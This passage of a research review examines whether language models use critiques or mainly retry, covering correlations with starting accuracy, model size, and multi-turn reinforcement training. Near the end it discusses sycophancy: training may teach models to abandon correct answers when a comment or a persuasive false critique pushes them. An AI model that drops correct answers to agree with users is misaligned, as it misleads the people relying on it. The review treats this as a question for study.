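Students that started higher gained less from critiques beyond what retrying gave them, but they also had less left to gain after retrying. The next table therefore adds the normalised gain calculated from the retry score, labelled as the share of leftover problems. It includes eleven students for ARC-AGI1 because the study has no per-student figures for GPT-OSS-120B on that task and two incompatible first-try scores for Gemma 4 31B.

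| Task | First try against extra points | First try against share of leftover problems |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | −0.77 | −0.45 |
| Codeforces | −0.72 | +0.58 |
| Linguini | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| ARC-AGI1 | +0.76 | +0.84 |

There is no consistent relation here between starting ability and the benefit of critiques. On Codeforces, the sign of the correlation depends on the measure. On the two puzzle tasks it is positive with either measure, because the weakest models stay near zero whatever critique they get. With thirteen independent models, a correlation beyond about ±0.56 would be unusual by chance, but these models come from four families, so they are not independent.

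Another comparison supports the capability reading. Accuracy after ten unaided attempts predicts how students rank after the same number of attempts with their best teacher, and it does so better than first-try accuracy. The rank correlations are 0.91 for ten attempts and 0.73 for the first try on Omni-MATH, 0.94 and 0.69 on Codeforces, 0.95 and 0.83 on Linguini, and 0.99 and 0.95 on ARC-AGI1. However, revising without a critique may draw on some of the skill of using feedback, so a high correlation does not rule that skill out.

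### A study that finds the opposite

In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that stronger models gain more. They tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model answered each problem up to twenty times and wrote feedback on its own answers. They calculated each model's normalised gain from its first-try accuracy to the accuracy of its best round.

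This gain rose with first-try accuracy. The Pearson correlation was 0.97 and 0.83 on two sets of programming problems, 0.33 on the 2025 AIME competition and 0.24 on Omni-MATH, and it averaged 0.50 over five tests. Tu and colleagues conclude that learning from experience is an emergent property that scales with capacity.

With only eight models, neither mathematics correlation is distinguishable from zero. Normalised gain can also favour models that start higher, and taking the best of twenty rounds adds luck, which has a larger effect near 100% accuracy. Neither effect is likely to explain a correlation of 0.97 on 128 programming problems.

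But the gain also includes whatever the models would have achieved by retrying without feedback. Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right, and it attributed 47.7 percent of them to the feedback. For most of the others, it credited the model's own reconsideration or rereading of the instructions, or could not identify a cause.

The results of Cupiał and colleagues allow nearly the same calculation, since their student models also commented on their own answers. The rank correlation between first-try accuracy and normalised gain is +0.12 on Omni-MATH and +0.56 on Codeforces. As in the study by Tu and colleagues, the relation is weak in mathematics and stronger in programming. On Codeforces, though, it comes from the four weakest student models, which solved under 10 percent of the problems at first and improved little. Among the other nine, the correlation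 is −0.33. Tu and colleagues tested no models that weak, so their strong result in programming needs another explanation.

### Student and teacher

Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the gain depends more on the student or on the teacher. They used each student's average gain to predict the gain of every pair that included that student, and measured how much of the variation the prediction accounted for. They then did the same with the teacher.

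The student explains 77.1 to 96.5 percent of the variation, depending on the task, and the teacher explains 1.3 to 12.4 percent. (Cupiał and colleagues' table gives slightly different ranges, 79.9 to 96.3 and 1.2 to 13.2.) In the conference version's abstract, they infer that the student's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct next attempt is the main limit on improvement.

The percentages don't support that inference, because a student's identity covers everything about it, including its base capability, its family's training, its formatting and length habits, and how much it gains from retrying without a teacher. On Codeforces, students' retry gains ranged from 1 to 44 points, with a standard deviation of 12.6. Their gains with their best teachers had a standard deviation of 11.9, so students differed as much without a teacher as with one. Subtracting the retry gain lowers the standard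 deviation to 6.9, which leaves smaller differences that skill in using critiques could explain.

The shares of variation also depend on which models are included. The students ranged from 1 to 120 billion parameters, and the teacher would look more important if the students were equally strong. For a given student, replacing its worst teacher with its best raised final accuracy by 9 to 16 points on average. When two teachers differed in first-try accuracy, the less accurate one still produced the better result in 30 to 41 percent of comparisons.

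The prompt can change how much a model appears to benefit from feedback. On a planning puzzle in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), as the feedback became more informative, GPT-5-Thinking did better under two styles of prompt and worse under a third. Its best result, 68 percent, came with the most suggestive feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best result, 18 percent, came with plain repeated prompting, which suggests that the content of the feedback didn't help it.

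A cleaner design would use different models to write the first answer, the comment and the revision. Pan, Phang and colleagues, in *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, vary the strength of the model in each role on programming tasks. If every reviser gets the same first answers and comments, differences between their revisions can't come from the first answers, though they can still come from the revisers' general ability.

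### What a trend with size can show

The size trend that Klissarov and colleagues report for the three Gemini 2.5 models, tested without extra training, could come entirely from the larger models' higher first-try accuracy. Their comparison of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems, is more informative. The two models had almost the same first-try accuracy, and GPT-5 pulled ahead over the following turns, so no choice of formula for measuring the gain can reverse the result. However, the experiment has no baseline in which the models retry without critiques. Gemma 4 31B overtook GPT-OSS-120B on Codeforces without critiques, and GPT-5 may likewise be better at finding a new approach when told to try again. If the two models had different teachers, the teachers' comments could also explain the result. The comparison doesn't show whether size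 matters, because neither company has published its model's parameter count.

Models in the same family share much of their training data and behavior, so a trend within a family is more likely to come from scale. In Cupiał and colleagues' results, this trend differed between families. The extra gain from the best teacher over retrying rose on all four tasks from Llama 1B to 3B to 8B, for example from 19 to 25 to 33 points on Codeforces and from 2 to 8 to 14 on Linguini. It fell from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B on all three tasks with figures for both. Testing only one of these families would therefore give a misleading picture of how feedback use changes with size.

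The Llama trend also depends on the scale of measurement. On Omni-MATH the extra gain rose from 17 to 24 to 26 points, but in log-odds it stayed roughly flat at 1.15, 1.08 and 1.19. All three models start between 4 and 12 percent, far enough below 100 percent that a critique with the same effect on the odds adds more points for the strongest of them.

Models from different families can be matched on starting score, but they then differ in training data, methods and output length. Their parameter counts are also less comparable, because GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would need models of different sizes that were trained the same way and have equal base capability, which could be produced by stopping the larger models' training early. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained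 a series that already contains models of different sizes with the same loss, and these scored about the same on tasks without critiques. If they also gained equally from critiques, size would affect those gains only through general ability.

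## Can feedback use be trained separately from first-try ability?

Two finished models always differ in more than their use of feedback. An experimenter can make a stricter comparison by training two versions of one model, one to answer in a single attempt and the other to revise after critiques. Both versions have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text), so neither size nor pre-training can explain a difference between them.

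If two versions of a model have equal first-try accuracy but the one that practiced with feedback gains more from critiques, the practice has changed something that first-try accuracy doesn't measure. The change may still be narrower than a skill in using critiques, so it matters what the practice rewarded.

### Practice with a teacher who knows the answer

Klissarov and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a program marks the results, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever led to a success becomes more likely. Each attempt is usually a single answer, but Klissarov and colleagues instead used a whole conversation of answers, comments and revisions. The model earned a reward of 1 when the program accepted an answer, which ended the conversation, and nothing if it had no right answer by the last turn.

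The teacher can be the same model as the student. Its only advantage is that its prompt contains the worked solution or the results of hidden tests. Training rewards the student only for a correct answer, not for agreeing with the teacher.

In the first experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 3 12B on Olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and tested them on 500 others. One version was trained on conversations. For comparison, another was trained by reinforcement learning on single answers, and a third on written solutions. All three improved by about the same amount on the first turn, but only the version trained on conversations kept pulling ahead over the later turns.

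*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related experiment with more controls. It shares all five of its authors, its model and its problem collection with the study by Klissarov and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication. The students practised in conversations of up to four turns and kept improving for up to ten turns in the test.

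Training on conversations gives a model more practice, since four turns can contain four answers. To control for this, Cook and colleagues trained another version on single answers with four times as many attempts per problem, 32 instead of 8. It matched the conversation-trained version on the first turn but fell steadily behind on later turns.

This control doesn't remove every advantage of training on conversations. The training algorithm favours attempts that scored above the average for a problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2 percent of single attempts. Then 8 attempts all fail 85 percent of the time, and 32 all fail 52 percent of the time. If a teacher raises the chance of success within a conversation to 20 percent, 8 conversations all fail only 17 percent of the time. Conversations therefore let a model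 learn from harder problems, which could have made it better at mathematics in general. But then its first answers should also have pulled ahead, and they stayed level.

Students that had practised on mathematics also made better use of comments on programming problems, and those that had practised on programming made better use of comments on mathematics. Training with a stronger teacher made little difference when all students were tested with the same teacher, so a student can learn to use comments by practising with a teacher no better than itself.

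### Gemini 2.5 Flash after practice on mathematics

Klissarov and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same kind of practice on a private set of mathematics problems. On HardMath2, the graduate-level problems, it was nearly as accurate as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested it outside mathematics, on three tasks with a teacher and ten without one. The table includes all three tasks with a teacher and five of those without.

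| Task | Teacher in the test | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Yes | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces | Yes | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini | Yes | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average of these three | Yes | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | No | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Maze Navigation | No | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
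| Circuit Decoding | No | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Word Chaining | No | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Aider (editing code) | No | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |

Training on single answers had no effect on scores for the three tasks with a teacher, while training on conversations raised them by 7 points on average. Linguini accounted for two thirds of the total gain. The other two tasks rose by 3 to 4 points, and the study gives no margins of error for them. It also gives a single score per task, without first-try accuracy, so these results can't show whether conversation training's lead arose in later turns, which only the Gemma experiments show directly.

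Across the ten tasks without a teacher, the conversation-trained version scored nearly 5 points higher than the untrained model on average and came first in seven. Its leads in those seven ranged from 0.3 points on film recommendations to 19 on the word-grouping puzzle. The three exceptions are in the last rows of the table. On Aider, training in mathematics made the model worse, by less than 3 points when it practiced in conversation and by 9 when it practiced on single answers. On Circuit Decoding, the version trained on single answers did best. In these ten tasks the model responds to a game or another environment rather than a critique, so the results are evidence of a more general skill in multi-turn exchanges.

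### Second answers and first answers in RLTF

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, conversely wanted critiques during training to improve a model's first answer, because users often have no critique to offer. They call this setting RL from text feedback, or RLTF. The student was Llama 3.1 8B and the critic was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. If the student's first answer was wrong, it received a critique and answered once more.

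The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the first answer, then by the second. The normalised gain, which here equals the repair rate, is in brackets. The first two tasks are logic and path-finding puzzles.

| Version | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8 → 11.9 (6%) | 3.4 → 3.4 (0%) | 37.6 → 58.3 (33%) |
| Trained on single answers | 37.3, second not reported | 38.5, second not reported | 52.6, second not reported |
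| Trained on two answers with a critique | 35.2 → 63.6 (44%) | 38.4 → 83.6 (73%) | 52.3 → 69.2 (35%) |
| Self-distillation | 80.2 → 89.6 (47%) | 83.0 → 89.2 (36%) | 54.8 → 72.5 (39%) |

Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary multi-turn training improves the second answer but brings little gain on the first. First answers did improve, from 5.8 to 35.2 percent correct on Knights and Knaves, but training on single answers achieved the same, so practice with critiques added nothing to the first answer on these tasks. The one large exception is Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid, where first-answer accuracy reached 95.0 percent after training with critiques and 12.5 percent after training on single answers. Song and colleagues don't explain this difference. A single misunderstanding may have caused most of the failures, in which case a model would need to learn the correction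 only once.

Song and colleagues needed a further step to extend the benefit to the model's first answer. In one method, self-distillation, they trained the model to produce, without a critique, the kind of answer it had given after one. In another, feedback modelling, the model also learned to predict what the critic would write. Both methods more than doubled first-try accuracy on the two puzzles in the table.

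Practice in conversation improved Gemma's later answers but improved its first answers no more than ordinary training did. On Knights and Knaves, Llama's first-try accuracy was 35 percent after training on two answers and 80 percent after self-distillation, but the share of errors it repaired was about the same (44 and 47 percent). First-try accuracy and use of feedback can therefore each change while the other stays roughly the same, which would be odd if they were the same ability.

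This second half of the argument is weaker than the first. The errors left after self-distillation are probably harder, so an equal repair rate could still reflect better use of critiques. The RLTF results also don't show that two-answer training improves the use of critiques more than single-answer training does, because the study reports no second-answer score for the version trained on single answers. On MATH-500, the version trained on two answers had a repair rate only 2 points higher than the untrained model's, so nearly all of the improvement in its second answers came from better first answers.

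The benefit to first answers may also be limited to some tasks. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback modelling on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a comparison for its own method. Over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, first answers averaged 39.1 percent with feedback modelling, 39.6 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, and 46.3 percent with the paper's own method, which uses critiques only when every attempt at a problem has failed.

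Copying may account for some of the repairs in the RLTF study. The printed instructions to the critic don't forbid it to reveal the answer, and it reveals the answer in two of the three printed examples that include a critique. In one, the student adds two numbers wrongly and the critic gives the correct total. In the other, the critic lists every square on the route through a grid, and the student only has to write the route out as "right, down, down, down". Even so, the untrained Llama repaired none of its Shortest Path errors with this critic, while the trained version repaired 73 percent. If critiques like this are typical, the model had to learn even to copy out a route.

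### Has the model only become readier to change its answer?

Practice may have taught these models to avoid repeating rejected answers, which is simpler than using critiques. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60 percent of the time, the right answer 20 percent of the time and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If it gives the common wrong answer and then tries again from scratch, it succeeds 20 percent of the time. If it has learned never to repeat a rejected answer, it succeeds 50 percent of the time (20 out of the remaining 40), even though all it has used from the critique is the fact that its first answer was wrong.

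In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, responding to its wrong answers only with requests such as "try again". The model's success over several turns was up to 14 percent higher than after training on single answers, and its first answers were no worse. Gemma showed the same pattern of equal first-try performance and better later performance after practice with a teacher who knew the solutions. Since the pattern can also appear when the feedback is only "try again", it can't by itself show that a model uses the content of critiques.

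Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the usual comparison. Their single-answer version gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70 percent of the problems it failed. Reinforcement learning on single answers concentrates a model's probability on its most likely answers, which makes repetition more likely. Some of the gap between the two kinds of training may therefore come from harm done by single-answer training. This can't be the main reason for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tasks with a teacher, where the single-answer version scored the same as the untrained model.

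Training in all of these studies would also reward a model for giving way to any comment, because a conversation normally ends when the answer is right. Every comment therefore followed a mistake, and a model never lost a reward by changing its answer. Suppose practice raises a model's repair rate from 20 to 40 percent and its harm rate from 5 to 20 percent, and 70 percent of its first answers are right. If only wrong answers receive a comment, as in these tests, accuracy after one comment rises from 76 to 82 percent. If every answer receives one, accuracy falls from 72.5 to 68 percent.

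Klissarov and colleagues raise this worry in their conclusion. They ask whether the same training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, and leave the question to later work. Sycophancy researchers already have the right measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model abandons a right answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, in which it abandons a wrong one. How often each happens after a rebuttal gives the harm rate and the repair rate, and a test of a model's readiness to change its answer needs both.

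According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a challenge that contains no information can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before replying, so the retry baseline should include an empty challenge. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi in which models were more likely to give way to a rebuttal with detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. The teachers in these experiments supplied detailed reasoning about errors, so a well-argued false critique would be the hardest test for a trained student.

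| Study | Tests the single-answer version over several attempts | Replaces the critique with an empty message or a bare verdict | Gives false critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Cook and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Song and colleagues | Not reported | Yes, a bare verdict | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, it uses no other kind | No |

None of the four gave the trained model a misleading critique. Song and colleagues came closest to running the retry control. They replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct, and the model's accuracy over two answers was lower than with full critiques. The content of the critiques therefore helped the model during training, but the comparison does not show how a model trained on full critiques would perform if given only the verdict.

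### Evidence that the content matters

Some of the results are hard to explain by readiness to change alone. Cook and colleagues tested their students on problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece over several turns. The untrained Gemma solved 92.0 percent of the mathematics problems when it saw them whole and 62.7 percent when it saw them in pieces. After training on single answers, the figures were 94.4 and 63.7 percent, and after training on conversations they were 94.1 and 69.9 percent. A student can't guess facts that the user has not yet mentioned, so it has to take in each new message to do well. All of the training problems were complete from the start, so the gain from training on conversations transferred to a format the student had not trained on. Readiness to change probably still helps, because a model that has answered too early must drop that answer when the next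 piece arrives.

Cook and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer after each comment. This probability showed no clear trend in the untrained model, but it rose over the conversation in a version trained on successful conversations. If training had only made the model more likely to abandon its answer, the probability would have spread over many alternatives, and the correct one would have gained little. The study lacks the same measurement after an empty comment for comparison.

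An example from Klissarov and colleagues shows both readiness and understanding. On the differential equation for which the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer three times, the trained version first made the same mistake, assuming that the solution shrinks to zero. After a hint, it accepted that the solution could tend to another constant but chose the wrong one. Before giving its third answer, which was correct, it wrote that the teacher had asked it to consider a limit of 1. The first change required only willingness to drop an assumption, while the second used a specific value from the teacher's comment.

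Another of their experiments points the other way. They trained a version of the model both to answer and to predict the teacher's comments, then let it criticise its own work without the solution. It did better than the student whose teacher could see the solution. If the gain came mainly from comments informed by the solution, removing the solution should have made the model do worse. But learning to predict critiques may have taught the model to find errors by itself, so this result isn't conclusive either.

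The easiest way to tell whether training teaches a model to use critiques or only makes it readier to change its answers would be to retest the existing trained models under four conditions: a correct critique, a bare "try again", a critique meant for a different problem, and a persuasive false critique of a right answer. If a trained model is only readier to change, its lead over the untrained model should be as large with "try again" as with the correct critique, and it should abandon more right answers than the untrained model does. If it has learned to use critiques, its lead should shrink when the critique's content is removed.

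### What training implies for a size threshold

Under either interpretation, practice changed how much a model gains after feedback without changing its size. Critiques did not help the untrained Llama 3.1 8B at all on Shortest Path, so a test of that model would have placed 8 billion parameters below the threshold for using feedback. A threshold found in untrained models is therefore the size at which ordinary training happens to produce the behaviour, not the size the behaviour requires.

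Not every kind of further training helps, though. Instruction tuning, which is different from practice in revising, did not help the GPT-3 models in the word-removal test. Figures that Liu and colleagues collected from released models suggest that the usual training may even hinder revision. The table gives the percentage of a model's answers over several turns that did not repeat an earlier one, before and after reinforcement learning on single answers.

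| Model size | Training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0 | 65.7 |

All four models repeated themselves more after the training, but the smaller ones had already repeated themselves more than the larger ones before it. A model that repeats its answer can't gain from a retry or a critique, so this could produce something like a threshold even if small models understood critiques well. The evidence is thin, because each size was trained differently and the models may differ in other ways.

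A model's size may still limit how good it can get through practice. Klissarov and colleagues compared a trained Flash with an untrained Pro. Pro might have moved ahead again if it had practised too, and the gap after equal practice would better measure what size contributes. The smallest student that practised with real critiques in these studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained models down to 1 billion, but only with "try again". These experiments therefore don't show whether practice with critiques would have helped models as small as the two smallest in the word-removal test.
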